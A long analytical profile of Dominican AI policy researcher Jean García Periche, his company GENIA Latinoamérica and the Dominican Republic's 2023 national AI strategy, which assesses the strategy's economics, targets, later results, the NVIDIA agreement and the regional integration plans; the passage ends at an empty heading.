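# Jean García Periche on AI strategy and governance for Latin America

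## Jean García Periche and GENIA Latinoamérica

Jean García Periche is a Dominican researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) policy and the co-founder and president of GENIA Latinoamérica (GENIA), an organisation that promotes AI research and development across Latin America. García Periche worked as a consultant on the Dominican Republic's national AI strategy, the *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (ENIA), which the government launched in October 2023. Under the name "IA por la Vida" (AI for Life), García Periche also campaigns for a Latin American treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. All of this work concerns the position of countries that import most of their AI and have little say over how others build it.

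### The consultancy on the national AI strategy

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out what a country hopes to gain from AI and what the state will do to get it. Most cover training, research funding, computing and data infrastructure, the use of AI in public services, and rules against misuse. Unlike a law, a strategy creates no rights or offences, and it changes little until ministries find staff and money for it. That is why the longer strategies, including the Dominican one, have chapters on financing, monitoring and indicators.

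The Dominican Republic has about eleven million people and no prospect of outspending the American and Chinese firms that build the leading AI models, but it controls its own schools, purchasing, data and regulation. A national AI strategy can point them in the same direction. The *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial de la República Dominicana* (ENIA, 2023), coordinated by OGTIC, the government's office for information and communication technologies, uses this argument. It quotes a study in which the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, and CAF, a Latin American development bank, note that governments set national priorities, public investment and the applicable rules. A published plan also gives lenders and foreign partners something definite to support.

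In a preface to the strategy, Joel Santos, the minister of the presidency, cites a forecast by the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers that AI would add $15.7 trillion to world output by 2030, with $500 billion of it in Latin America. Santos presents this as an opportunity, but the region has roughly 8 per cent of the world's people and would get only about 3 per cent of the gain. If such forecasts can be trusted, this one is a better reason to worry that Latin America will miss out.

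The Dominican government committed to an AI strategy in its June 2022 innovation policy. OGTIC writes in the strategy's executive summary that the development bank CAF helped with the method, while the Central American Bank for Economic Integration (CABEI, or BCIE in Spanish) paid for an expert consultant in AI policy. OGTIC does not name the consultant there, but the credits list García Periche as president of GENIA and consultant to CABEI. The consultancy probably took place between the June 2022 commitment and the strategy's launch in October 2023. It is the best-documented part of García Periche's career because the client's own publication records it.

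It is harder to say how large the role was, because the credits list more than fifteen other people, including Bartolomé Pujals, then head of OGTIC, and do not attribute chapters to anyone. The Org's *Jean García Periche*, a page on a website of professional profiles, describes the consultancy as developing "the region's first national AI strategy". That is an overstatement if "the region" means Latin America, since Brazil and Chile both published strategies in 2021. At the launch, President Luis Abinader claimed only that it was the first in Central America and the Caribbean, according to ensegundos.do's news report *Presidente Luis Abinader lanza la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023).

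### Other roles and affiliations

The main sources for García Periche's career beyond the consultancy are a profile on The Org and a first-person biography on the website of the University of Oxford's Latin American Centre. Both are undated. The Oxford biography does not mention CABEI or the ENIA. It is evidence of some connection with the Centre, but not of an academic appointment, since it does not describe any post at Oxford.

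García Periche claims two ventures in the Oxford text, GENIA and E-Quality. E-Quality is a digital skills training centre that aims to improve the quality of education with AI. The Org also lists the Centro de Innovación Política (Centre for Political Innovation), which García Periche founded to promote technological innovation and regulatory frameworks. Neither biography includes founding dates, student numbers, publications or named projects for any of the three. E-Quality and the Centro de Innovación Política may well have done useful work, but the evidence for it is García Periche's own description or a profile that is probably based on one.

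The fellowships and networks are more numerous. They belong to a small international circuit that brings policy people from developing countries into discussions of AI governance:

- **AI Connect**, a programme of the US State Department and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Both biographies list it.
- **The Responsible AI Fellowship** of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank. Only The Org lists it.
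- **The Future Society**, a non-profit that works on AI governance, where García Periche reports an earlier role as an AI policy affiliate. Only the Oxford biography has this one.
- **AI4Gov**, a European Union network, for which García Periche is a "global ambassador" in both biographies.
- **The Global AI Ethics Institute**, also in both. García Periche writes of serving on it, and The Org specifies a seat on the executive board.
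- **The International Group of Artificial Intelligence**, on whose global advisory board García Periche reports sitting. This appears only in the Oxford text.

The two biographies may share an origin, so an entry that appears in both is not much better supported than an entry in one. None of the entries has a date. Titles such as "ambassador" and "affiliate" are weak evidence of involvement, since they can mean anything from regular work to being listed on a web page.

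The Stimson Center set up its fellowship with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, which pays for it, to examine how AI applications affect developing countries. Fellows receive a stipend, join a series of structured online discussions, and contribute a final video. Microsoft says the aim is to give a wider range of people a voice in how AI develops. This is close to García Periche's own theme, but Microsoft has an obvious interest in how poorer countries regulate its products.

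In the Oxford biography, García Periche also describes a research programme covering the use of AI in global governance, regional integration in Latin America, and the epistemology of transhumanism and virtual minds. The last topic is roughly what people can know about technologically altered humans and about minds that exist in software. This philosophical interest is unusual in someone whose documented work is public policy, and it has had no apparent influence on the policy documents. The Org lists studies in AI, cognitive science and public administration at Stanford University, Singularity University and other places, but doesn't specify the courses or degrees.

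### What GENIA is

GENIA describes itself as a regional research and development platform in the University of Oxford biography and as a company, GENIA Latinoamerica, P.B.C., in a letter to the US government. The initials stand for public benefit corporation, a for-profit company under US state law whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose. Its directors must weigh that purpose alongside shareholders' returns. GENIA is neither a charity nor an intergovernmental body, though a reader who saw "regional platform" in a government document might think it was the latter.

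GENIA's founding date is uncertain. García Periche was already president by October 2023, when ensegundos.do reported on the launch of the ENIA. He has said that GENIA was "incubated at NASA Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley", which seems likelier to refer to a private programme at the site than to support from NASA. The Org's *Felipe Castro Quiles*, a profile of GENIA's chief executive, lists a "Ventures Incubator at NASA Ames Research Center" that Castro Quiles completed in September 2018, and names Singularity University as the provider. Singularity University is a private business that ran courses and start-up programmes, for years from rented premises on the Ames site. If GENIA began there, García Periche's description is accurate about the location but is not evidence of NASA's approval, and the company would date from about 2018. However, the profile does not connect the programme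 with GENIA, and the incubation claim comes only from García Periche.

Castro Quiles has a background more in business than in research. The Org lists a master's degree in international marketing, many short-course certificates (one in deep learning) and a second company, Emerging Rule, which applies AI to school education. The two leaders seem to have divided the work by country, though there is little evidence of this. García Periche spoke for GENIA beside the Dominican president, and Castro Quiles wrote to Washington.

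The fullest statement of what GENIA Latinoamérica stands for is its *Response to Request for Information*, a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards. The letter is undated, but it answers NIST's request for advice on a plan for global AI standards under Executive Order 14110, so it was written after President Biden signed the order at the end of October 2023. Castro Quiles asks for terminology that reflects the cultural diversity of the United States and its growing Hispanic population, for data practices that respect cultural differences, and for Latin American partners to take part in the work through the State Department. The letter sums up the company's aim as bringing Latin America into the global AI landscape.

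The letter is thin as technical advice. Castro Quiles calls for "sophisticated algorithms" to ensure fair representation but names none, and proposes no test or threshold NIST could use to identify a culturally inclusive system. Politically, the letter identifies with the United States, which it calls "our country". It praises AI development in line with "Western values" and argues that including partners in the hemisphere would put US influence at the forefront of AI innovation. By contrast, OGTIC names stronger national autonomy in technology as a central purpose of the ENIA. The two positions can be reconciled, since a small country might seek autonomy by working closely with the United States rather than alone. Still, GENIA's president helped with the ENIA, while its chief executive presented Latin America to a US agency as a source of American strength. Because each document suited its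 audience, neither is a safe guide to the views of GENIA's other leader.

GENIA describes its business as research and development, but neither the NIST letter nor the biographies of its two leaders identify a model, dataset, piece of software or research paper that it has produced. Its record consists of that letter and a memorandum of understanding with two Dominican government bodies, signed around the launch of the ENIA, to create LATAM 4.0, a coalition meant to carry out a regional AI strategy. On this evidence, GENIA has worked as an advocate and a broker between governments, companies and universities rather than as a laboratory. That role can be valuable in a region where few bodies fill it.

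GENIA's current status is also unclear. *Felipe Castro Quiles*, a profile on Thinkers360, a site for business speakers and consultants, has entries up to June 2026. It lists him as founder and chief executive of GENIA Americas Corporation and gives the company's founding date as 2026. It also lists him as co-founder of LATAM 4.0, but doesn't mention GENIA Latinoamérica or García Periche. The new company could be a successor to GENIA Latinoamérica, a sister firm or a new venture with a similar name. The newsletters he published in May and June 2026 deal mostly with mindset and leadership and, judging by their titles and summaries, none is about building AI in Latin America.

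### Evidence about García Periche's own views

Signed columns, interviews and recorded talks by García Periche are hard to find. The only readily available first-person text is the one-paragraph Oxford biography. Evidence of García Periche's views therefore comes from a government strategy, GENIA's letters and agreements, and a few of García Periche's own statements.

The strategy is by far the longest and the least personal. OGTIC calls it a collective effort and describes working groups and an open public consultation that involved hundreds of people from government, business, universities and civil society. The text shows what the Dominican government was willing to adopt and that García Periche, as a paid expert, helped produce it. It cannot show that García Periche wrote or agreed with any given sentence, because consultants draft to a brief and officials add and remove text. García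 Periche may even have argued against some proposals in the ENIA.

GENIA's documents are somewhat better evidence of García Periche's own views, since he presides over the company. But Castro Quiles alone signed the NIST letter, and a memorandum of understanding contains what several parties could accept. The ENIA proposes the LATAM 4.0 project, García Periche was a consultant on the ENIA and heads the company that signed an agreement to create the project, and Castro Quiles claims to have co-founded it. The published documents don't show whether LATAM 4.0 began as a GENIA idea that the government took up or as a government idea that GENIA joined.

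García Periche's own statements are the most important evidence, but also the scarcest. Besides the Oxford biography, there is a remark from the launch of the ENIA, which ensegundos.do paraphrased. García Periche argued that the Dominican Republic should count as a key player in the region because AI has become a geopolitical matter that will help set the rules of the world order this century. Because the wording is the reporter's, it is good evidence of the general position but poor evidence of its exact terms. The biography is in García Periche's own words, but people write biographies to make a good impression, and this one announces commitments without arguing for them. More statements may exist. The Stimson Center, for example, publishes its fellows' final videos, and even a ten-minute talk would add a good deal to what is available.

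Agreement between the sources is the most useful test of which positions are García Periche's own. The University of Oxford biography has García Periche naming regional integration and a ban on autonomous weapons as personal causes. Where either cause also appears in the ENIA or a GENIA document, it is reasonable to think García Periche supports the general aim and may have helped to include it. Where a proposal appears only in the ENIA, such as one on data centre design or funding for a training programme, it is safer to attribute it to the Dominican government.

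## The Dominican national AI strategy and its plan for development

The ENIA is a government document of about a hundred pages, and most of its proposals have no counterpart in García Periche's own statements. It is still the most complete programme that bears his name, so it matters how much of it a consultant could have shaped and whether the plan makes sense.

### García Periche's part in the text

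The strategy's credits suggest that García Periche had a more central role than an ordinary contributor. He most probably appears under "technical content", while the staff of the government's innovation cabinet appear under "technical support". In a 2026 copy of the strategy, OGTIC added four names to the cabinet's team and left García Periche's entry where it was.

CABEI, the bank that paid for the consultancy, gave a similar account in a press release at the launch. It wrote that its support had defined the strategy's axes and objectives and identified the actions and conditions needed to carry it out (CABEI, 2023). Since that support consisted of paying for a consultant, this probably comes close to describing García Periche's brief. If so, the brief covered the basic structure of the whole strategy. However, CABEI does not name García Periche, and funders tend to describe their own contributions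 generously.

*Melissa Michelle Muñoz Suro*, a biography from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, credits its subject, OGTIC's director of innovation, with leading the strategy's development. OGTIC also convened a board of senior officials from twenty state institutions (it lists only nineteen), including both houses of Congress, the Supreme Court and the central bank. Board members, working groups and participants in the public consultation all proposed changes. Only earlier drafts could show who contributed which ideas, but García Periche probably helped set the structure and objectives.

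### The argument from productivity to a regional hub

OGTIC starts from a World Bank diagnosis that the Dominican economy grew much faster than the Latin American average for two decades, but did so by adding workers, buildings and machines without making each much more productive.

Economists usually separate growth through accumulation from growth through productivity with the equation Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a), where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and a is a number between 0 and 1. A is productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labour don't explain. Because a is less than 1, each extra machine adds less than the one before if the number of workers stays the same. Growth through accumulation therefore slows down, while A can in principle keep rising. The World Bank thinks the Dominican model is reaching this limit, links it to stagnant wages, and lists inadequate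 human capital among the obstacles.

OGTIC's answer is innovation, with AI as the main tool, but this addresses only part of the diagnosis. The World Bank recommended better human capital, more competitive markets, faster innovation, less wasteful public spending and more resilience to shocks. An AI strategy can help with skills and innovation, and perhaps with spending. But none of the planned initiatives addresses competition policy, and firms that face little competition have little reason to adopt AI or anything else that would make them more productive.

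The next step comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that governments should direct innovation towards large public problems, or "missions", instead of only correcting market failures. The standard example is the Apollo programme, which had a clear goal and a deadline. OGTIC proposes missions in agriculture, public safety, energy efficiency, financial inclusion, health and transport. These are policy areas rather than missions in Mazzucato's sense, because nobody could say when the government had completed one. Halving the losses from a particular crop disease within five years, for example, would be a mission.

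OGTIC also adopts Mazzucato's idea of the entrepreneurial state. In this view, the state must go beyond tax breaks, invest in skills, computing and research itself, and accept that some projects will fail. The argument is stronger for rich countries, because Mazzucato's best-known cases involve American agencies that could afford many failures. The Dominican state has less money to absorb failures and fewer specialists to choose the projects.

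OGTIC expects this investment to produce technological sovereignty, which it defines as the ability to develop, adapt, control and use technology without depending too much on other countries or foreign companies. It also aims for data sovereignty, which means storing and processing Dominican data in the country on secure infrastructure. With both in place, the country would become a regional hub that attracts investment and sells computing services to its neighbours.

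The last two aims conflict. If Guatemala or Jamaica valued data sovereignty as much as the Dominican Republic does, they would keep their data at home instead of sending it to Santo Domingo. OGTIC partly avoids the problem by sometimes referring to keeping data "in the region" rather than in the country. That would be a reasonable compromise, but it needs agreements between governments, which would have to come from the strategy's fourth pillar, on regional cooperation.

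### What the economic forecasts imply

Under the PricewaterhouseCoopers forecast, Latin America would receive 3.2 per cent of the worldwide gain from AI. That is about half the region's share of world output, which is roughly 6.5 per cent at market exchange rates.

If world output without AI were 100, Latin America would produce 6.5. Joel Santos puts the worldwide gain from AI at up to 16 per cent, so world output could reach 116. Latin America would get 3.2 per cent of the extra 16, or about 0.5, bringing its output to 7.0. That is about 8 per cent more than without AI, but the region's share of world output would fall from 6.5 to 6.0 per cent.

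This does not refute the strategy, since OGTIC could reply that a plan is meant to beat the forecast. But then the forecast cannot also be evidence of what the plan will bring. The forecast dates from 2017, before the current generation of AI models, and its regional total does not show the Dominican Republic's share.

The strategy misstates a figure on how AI could affect work. OGTIC writes that AI language models could affect at least 1 per cent of the tasks of about 80 per cent of American workers, but its source, *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, gives at least 10 per cent of tasks. OGTIC correctly reports the paper's other main result, that about 19 per cent of workers could see an effect on at least half of their tasks. The wrong figure is probably a typing mistake, but it makes the possible effect on most workers look trivial.

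Eloundou and colleagues measured exposure rather than job losses. They counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. Their estimates cover the United States, where far more people work in offices and far fewer in informal jobs than in the Dominican Republic. The study found that higher-paid occupations tend to be more exposed, so Dominican workers may face less disruption at first, but they would also have fewer tasks that AI could speed up. OGTIC doesn't provide a Dominican estimate, which would have been more useful to the government.

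### Smart government, the talent hub and the data hub

OGTIC divides its first pillar, smart government, into governance *of* AI, *with* AI and *by* AI. Governance of AI means rules and institutions: a new data protection law, an ethics code, a ban on autonomous weapons, and "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies test new services while regulators watch. Governance with AI means tools that help civil servants, such as chatbots that answer questions from the public and software that looks for signs of fraud in public contracts. Governance by AI means automating administrative work, including through autonomous systems that analyse large amounts of data and make decisions.

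Governance by AI carries by far the most risk, because a mistaken automated decision could stop someone's benefits, while a chatbot's mistake might send them to the wrong office. OGTIC does not specify which decisions should be left to people, but it promises to tell citizens when a system profiles them or makes decisions about them, to create ways to seek redress, and to certify suppliers before the state buys from them. It also proposes star ratings from users, which would help identify slow or confusing services but not discrimination, because someone refused by a system cannot see how it treated others.

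The second pillar is a talent and innovation hub called #YoSoyFuturoRD ("I am the future DR"), a coalition of companies, universities, public bodies and civil society groups. Its plans include certificates in basic AI skills for 10,000 students, support for a data science degree and an AI master's at the public university in Santo Domingo, research laboratories, start-up incubators and a network of Dominican professionals abroad. OGTIC also plans AI lessons in schools, teacher training and tax incentives for companies that retrain staff.

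The action plan makes the hub directly responsible for the certificates, the laboratories and a public data repository, among other things, so the hub could become a single point of failure. If the coalition never gets staff and a budget, all of these will stall. Training also has to match demand from employers. OGTIC recognises the risk that skilled people will emigrate, and graduates with an AI master's and no suitable job at home are the most likely to leave.

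The third pillar, the data hub, looks like the most expensive part of the plan. It would connect public databases through common standards while leaving them with the institutions that hold them, and add a "data lake", a large store of data in its original form. It would also include supercomputers and graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. OGTIC says the government will borrow from multilateral banks to pay for this equipment, then sell storage and processing to other countries.

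Development banks lend at lower rates than commercial lenders, and Dominican researchers would benefit from access to computing. But GPUs lose much of their value within a few years as faster ones arrive, while these loans often run for decades. The plan works only if the GPUs bring in enough revenue, or help researchers enough, to justify the loan before they become obsolete. OGTIC gives no loan amount, number of chips, electricity cost or estimate of demand. The action plan covers the entire data hub in a single entry, with a 2025 deadline.

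### Money and indicators

The strategy has a chapter on financing but no total budget. OGTIC gives priority to the talent and data hubs and names a state Innovation Support Fund, multilateral loans and private investment as funding sources. The only large figure comes from the earlier innovation policy, which aims to raise spending on research and development to 1 per cent of GDP by 2030, or over $1.2 billion a year in an economy that produces somewhat more than $120 billion. OGTIC does not specify how much of this would go to AI or how much companies would contribute. Two years after the launch, Dominican Today's *Challenges for Dominican Republic in the face of growing Artificial Intelligence capabilities* (2025) still placed the country among those lagging in AI investment.

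The indicators are more precise. These are some of the targets that OGTIC set specifically for the ENIA:

| Indicator | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministries and other main state bodies that have adopted AI | 25% | 50% | 70% |
| Main state bodies with adequate computing for large datasets | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Public training programmes in AI | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Low-income residents with basic or intermediate digital skills | 15% | 30% | 60% |
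| Companies that innovate and spend on research | 1% | 10% | 15% |

These targets have no starting values, so it is hard to judge how ambitious they are. A tenfold rise in the share of innovative companies between 2025 and 2027 looks unrealistic from any starting point. OGTIC coordinates the strategy and would also supply the data for most of the AI targets, so poor results would reflect on the office reporting them.

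OGTIC took many other indicators from the government's Digital Agenda 2030, including goals of $300 million in venture capital funds and 25 regional offices of large technology companies. One target is a score of 75 on access to credit in the World Bank's *Doing Business* report, which the Bank had discontinued in 2021. The most serious omission is a measure of output per worker. The strategy is justified as a response to slow productivity growth, but the government could meet every target without learning whether it had solved that problem.

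### Results by late 2026

OGTIC counts 50 initiatives in the action plan, though the plan's numbered entries add up to 55. The record on six of them is mixed:

| Initiative | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New directorate to run the strategy | 2024 | Unclear |
| Ethics code for AI | 2025 | In force for public services since 2026 |
| Interoperability strategy, so that public databases can exchange information | 2024–2025 | Decree on data governance and interoperability in 2026 |
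| Data hub | 2023–2025 | Unclear |
| Centre of excellence for AI in public administration | 2026 | Agreement with NVIDIA on a broader centre; opening unconfirmed |
| AI certificates for 10,000 students | 2023–2030 | Separate programme for a million people since September 2026 |

The ethics code is the clearest result. Fernández reported in June 2026, in *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética*, that the government would approve it within days. The government had done so by November, according to Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic to develop AI regulations for public sector in 2027* (2026). The code includes principles on data protection, non-discrimination, due process and human oversight. It also provides for impact assessments of systems that could significantly affect people's rights or their access to essential services. These provisions partly address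 the worry about governance by AI.

However, the code the government adopted for public services is narrower than the one OGTIC had proposed in the plan, which covered the design of AI in the Dominican Republic. Dominican Today reports that the Ministry of Public Administration will draft general rules for the public sector in 2027 and is now preparing a framework of digital skills for civil servants. The ENIA had given the leading role to the new directorate, so responsibility for AI policy may have moved, or the ministry may have filled a gap.

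The training programme has grown far beyond the original plan. President Luis Abinader launched RD Inteligente on 10 September 2026 to give a million people free training in AI (Presidencia de la República Dominicana, *Presidente Luis Abinader lanza programa “RD Inteligente”*, 2026). *Gobierno se propone capacitar a un millón de personas en inteligencia artificial* (Cueva Valenzuela, 2026) reports that the programme has three levels, from basic literacy to specialisation, and was already running at the launch. A million people is about a tenth of the population and a hundred times the ENIA's target for certificates, but the targets are not equivalent because a short introductory course is easier to provide at scale than a professional certificate. Completion rates and later employment would be better measures than enrolment.

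The status of the data protection law and the two university degrees, all due in 2025, is also unclear. Governments often publicise new programmes more than they report on old ones, so this is not evidence of failure.

### NVIDIA and technological sovereignty

On 14 October 2025 the Dominican government signed a memorandum of understanding with NVIDIA, the American company that designs most of the GPUs used for AI. DR1's *Presidency announces landmark AI partnership with NVIDIA, launching regional center of excellence* (2025) describes its aims as speeding up the national AI strategy and laying a foundation for digital sovereignty. The main project is a Centre of Excellence in Artificial Intelligence for training and research. The priority areas are health, education, transport, public safety, finance and tourism, according to Dominican Today's *Government and NVIDIA sign memorandum to promote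 AI training, innovation, and research* (2025). Dominican Today's *Paliza to lead visit to NVIDIA Centers of Excellence in Miami* (2025) reported that a delegation including OGTIC's director, Edgar Batista, was due to visit two similar centres in Miami in November.

Abinader said the centre would make the country a creator of technology rather than a consumer, according to GovConExec. The claim has some merit, because sovereignty in the ENIA's sense includes the ability to adapt and improve technology, which requires training and equipment. The Dominican Republic cannot make advanced chips, and the plan for the data hub already assumed that the country would buy GPUs abroad. Some dependence was unavoidable, and a supplier that also trains local engineers is better than one that only delivers hardware.

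But the ENIA defines sovereignty partly as independence from foreign companies, and on that measure the agreement may well be a step backwards. Software written for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, usually needs changes before it runs on a competitor's hardware, and engineers who learn only NVIDIA's tools will tend to build systems that need its chips. The US government also restricts exports of NVIDIA's most advanced chips. OGTIC had planned a national standard based on open-source software, partly so that the state could inspect the systems it uses. The location of the building matters less for sovereignty than whether the centre follows that standard, who owns the models and data it produces, and whether it can buy from other suppliers.

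A memorandum of understanding usually creates few binding obligations, so the government may still be able to settle these points. It would have the most bargaining power before it buys large amounts of equipment.

### Saillant's criticism and the proposed advisory council

Said Saillant, a Dominican specialist in AI and public policy, said in a July 2024 interview reported by EnSegundos that many people in the country lack elementary digital skills, such as using a computer properly, and need to learn how to recognise reliable information. If Saillant is right, a strategy that puts supercomputers and master's degrees among its priorities starts at too advanced a level. The ENIA has a digital skills target for low-income residents, but it aims to reach only 15 per cent of them by 2025. RD Inteligente's basic level addresses the problem more directly, though it isn't clear that Saillant's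 criticism influenced it, and an AI course is of limited use to people who can't yet use a computer.

Saillant also said that parts of the ENIA were already out of date, and recommended revising it monthly or quarterly with advice from experts in economics, ethics and technology. OGTIC had already planned quarterly progress meetings and allowed for revisions. Changing the whole strategy every month would do more harm than good, because universities cannot redesign degrees that often and ministries cannot rework large purchases that often. It would make more sense to keep the objectives stable and update the action plan.

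The case for outside advice is stronger, because OGTIC planned to evaluate results with experts from #YoSoyFuturoRD, the coalition that would run many of the projects and receive much of the money. In *AI Advisory Council for Sustainable Economic Growth and Ethical Innovation* (October 2024), Saillant, Kozaronek and colleagues proposed a National AI Advisory Council (CANIA) with strategic, tactical and operational layers. It would bring together the state, companies and other groups, and support the creation of a Latin American large language model.

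CANIA differs from the ENIA on who should lead. Saillant and colleagues want the private sector to drive the adoption of AI because public research and education are weak. OGTIC wants the state to invest first because of similar weaknesses. Companies can move faster and know which tools they need, but they have little incentive to pay for basic skills that workers can take to a competitor. This is a reason for the state to fund education and for companies to lead in applying AI. A council with many business members would need strict rules on conflicts of interest to avoid repeating the problem with #YoSoyFuturoRD.

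A bill in the Dominican Congress would create the National Council for Artificial Intelligence (CONIA), a separate body from the similarly named CANIA. DR1 reports that CONIA would oversee AI systems and define the national AI plan, so it would have powers that CANIA, an advisory council, would lack. If Congress passed the bill, the next national strategy would come from CONIA rather than OGTIC.

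## Regional integration and a Latin American voice in AI governance

At the ENIA's launch, García Periche linked the country's regional role to AI's influence on the rules of the world order. This is García Periche's clearest public statement on why a small country should care who governs AI.

En Segundos reports the claim as the country "debe verse como un actor enclave regional", which can mean that others should see the country this way or that it should see itself this way. The second reading fits the occasion better, since the speakers included the officials who would run the strategy. "Enclave" is probably a slip for "clave", meaning key, although Dominican Republic Live's *Abinader heads launch of National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* also has "regional enclave player". The two reports only weakly confirm each other, because they are almost identical and the English one credits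 the presidency's website. The Spanish report also attributes a quotation about a weapons treaty to Abinader, while the English one attributes it to Santos.

### The argument for acting as a region

The remark explains why the country might want influence, but not why it should seek it with its neighbours. OGTIC argues in the ENIA that only a regional approach will let the country expand its AI industry and protect human rights. It also cites an OECD and CAF recommendation that governments explore a joint AI strategy for the region's public sector.

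The economic argument is that regional integration spreads fixed costs over more people. Suppose a system that answers health questions in Latin American Spanish and Portuguese costs $10 million to build. That is about 90 cents for each Dominican, but only about 1.5 cents for each of the region's roughly 650 million people. At the launch, María Isabel Mejía of CAF also pointed to the region's scale, saying that Latin America's economy exceeds $5 trillion and would be the world's fourth largest if the region were a single country. She added that the region's AI market would generate $500 billion by 2030. Santos uses the same figure for AI's contribution to the region's output, which is a different quantity. Output could rise by $500 billion while most of the spending on AI went to foreign suppliers.

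Data, talent and computing power also become more useful when countries share them. A small country sees few cases of a rare disease, has few specialists in any one branch of AI, and may not have enough work to keep a supercomputer busy. LATAM-GPT, a large language model, is a good example of such sharing. More than 50 institutions developed it together, according to RedCLARA's *Collaboration Could Be the Latin American Model for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and Chile's national AI centre, CENIA, leads the project. CENIA's role suggests that a national research centre can organise this kind of work without a new international agency.

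The number of countries in the region also matters in negotiations, since Latin America and the Caribbean have 33 of the 193 votes in the UN General Assembly. But a bloc has influence only if its members agree, and companies don't get one large market if they must follow twenty different sets of rules. Levy Daniel (2025), in *Regional cooperation crucial for AI safety and governance in Latin America*, notes that a growing number of the region's countries have drafted or passed AI bills, which vary in how fully they cover safety. Governments also compete for the same investment.

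### LATAM 4.0 and the memorandum with GENIA

The ENIA's fourth pillar, "regional scale", is meant to extend the other three beyond the country's borders. Its first project is LATAM 4.0, the coalition intended to carry out a regional AI strategy. OGTIC also wants the coalition to run joint science projects and promote exports from "Industry 4.0", its term for production that uses automation, connected devices and data analysis. The deadline for the project is 2030.

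The Ministry of the Presidency, OGTIC and GENIA agreed to create LATAM 4.0 in the memorandum of understanding that the government announced at the launch. The agreement seems to have gone further than the ENIA. Both launch reports describe LATAM 4.0 as also being the platform for creating the talent hub (#YoSoyFuturoRD) and the data hub, which are separate pillars in the ENIA. On paper, this gave GENIA a part in three of the strategy's four pillars.

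García Periche had advised the government on the strategy and then headed the only company that the reports name as a party to the agreement. This is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, because advisers who may gain from a project have a reason to recommend it, even if they act in good faith. The conflict is somewhat less serious because OGTIC assigns GENIA no task in the ENIA itself, the credits publicly list both of García Periche's positions, and few Dominican organisations were working on regional AI policy in 2023. But the launch reports do not mention a competition for the role, any payment, or rules separating his advisory work from the later partnership. The government could have removed much of the doubt by explaining how it chose GENIA.

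It is unclear what became of LATAM 4.0, or whether any government, university or company outside the Dominican Republic joined it. Castro Quiles lists himself as a co-founder, which suggests that the project existed in some form.

### CLIC and the other regional plans

The most ambitious proposal in the fourth pillar is the *Consejo Latinoamericano de Innovación y Conocimiento* (CLIC), or Latin American Council for Innovation and Knowledge. OGTIC describes it as the first international agency for AI research and development in Latin America. The foreign ministry was to lead its creation by 2024, a very short deadline for a body that would need member states, a budget and probably a treaty. CERN, the European physics laboratory, was first proposed in 1949 and legally founded in 1954.

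OGTIC set these targets for regional work:

| Indicator | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American countries taking part in CLIC | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Joint projects shared through CLIC | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| AI publications by Dominican teams with colleagues in the region | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| International coordination projects | 15 | 30 | 50 |

The targets require a lot of diplomacy and very little research. One active laboratory can publish ten papers in a year, but persuading every Latin American government to join is extremely hard. Reaching 100 per cent membership would also conflict with another of the pillar's aims, integrating with countries that share the Dominican Republic's democratic values, because Cuba and Nicaragua would have to be members. OGTIC seems to want CLIC to be both a scientific body open to everyone and a club of democracies. It is unclear whether the government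 ever founded CLIC.

OGTIC also plans to develop regional data repositories on health, the environment and migration from 2024 to 2030. There is good reason to share health and environmental data, because epidemics and hurricanes cross borders and early warning helps everyone. Sharing migration data is more delicate. OGTIC expects it to make migration control more efficient, but a mistaken record could follow a person from one country to the next. In a related plan for exchanging data across borders, OGTIC promises to protect the privacy of "citizens", a word that may exclude migrants.

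"Diplomacy 4.0" is a plan to make AI part of foreign policy. The foreign ministry and OGTIC were to sign an agreement on it in 2023, and the foreign service's training institute was to offer diplomats a course from 2024. The institute hosted an event on AI governance in June 2026, and OGTIC's director, Edgar Batista, was due to speak there, according to the programme for Globethics' *Fortaleciendo las voces de la sociedad civil de América Latina* (2026). This is some evidence of cooperation between diplomats and technology officials, but it does not show that the course opened.

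Finally, OGTIC wanted an agreement in the Americas by 2025 to defend democratic values in the development of AI. Its plan refers to countries of "the hemisphere", which could include the United States. OGTIC planned to work through allies such as the Alliance for Development in Democracy, which Costa Rica, Panama and the Dominican Republic founded and Ecuador later joined. The outcome is also uncertain.

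### GENIA's advice to the US standards agency

In GENIA's letter to NIST, Castro Quiles argues for regional cooperation on the company's behalf. He asks for inclusive terminology and for language that supports a regional AI strategy in the Americas. The second request is a foreign policy proposal, though he presents it as a technical one.

García Periche's request for culturally representative data doesn't include a test, but one could compare a system's error rates across groups. In an op-ed reproduced in NYU McSilver's *Rep. Espaillat and Pierre-Louis outline “regional strategy for ethical AI”*, Adriano Espaillat and Rose Pierre-Louis cite a study of systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was below 1 per cent for light-skinned men and as high as 35 per cent for darker-skinned women. If a test set had nine photographs of light-skinned men for every one of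 a darker-skinned woman, error rates of 1 and 35 per cent would give an overall rate of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 35 = 4.4 per cent, and a buyer who saw only that average would miss the high error rate for darker-skinned women.

A useful standard would therefore require suppliers to report errors separately for each group. For speech recognition, that could mean separate results for Dominican, Mexican and Argentine Spanish. GENIA could have given NIST this concrete proposal in a paragraph.

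Castro Quiles also asks NIST to consider how AI will work across the region's different legal systems and to involve governments, companies, academics and community representatives. He argues for regional partners partly on economic grounds, saying that a wider range of contributors would produce systems that more people want to use. That is plausible, but he describes only benefits under a heading on costs. NIST published its plan for global engagement in July 2024, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025. There is no evidence that GENIA's letter changed the plan.

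### The House resolutions

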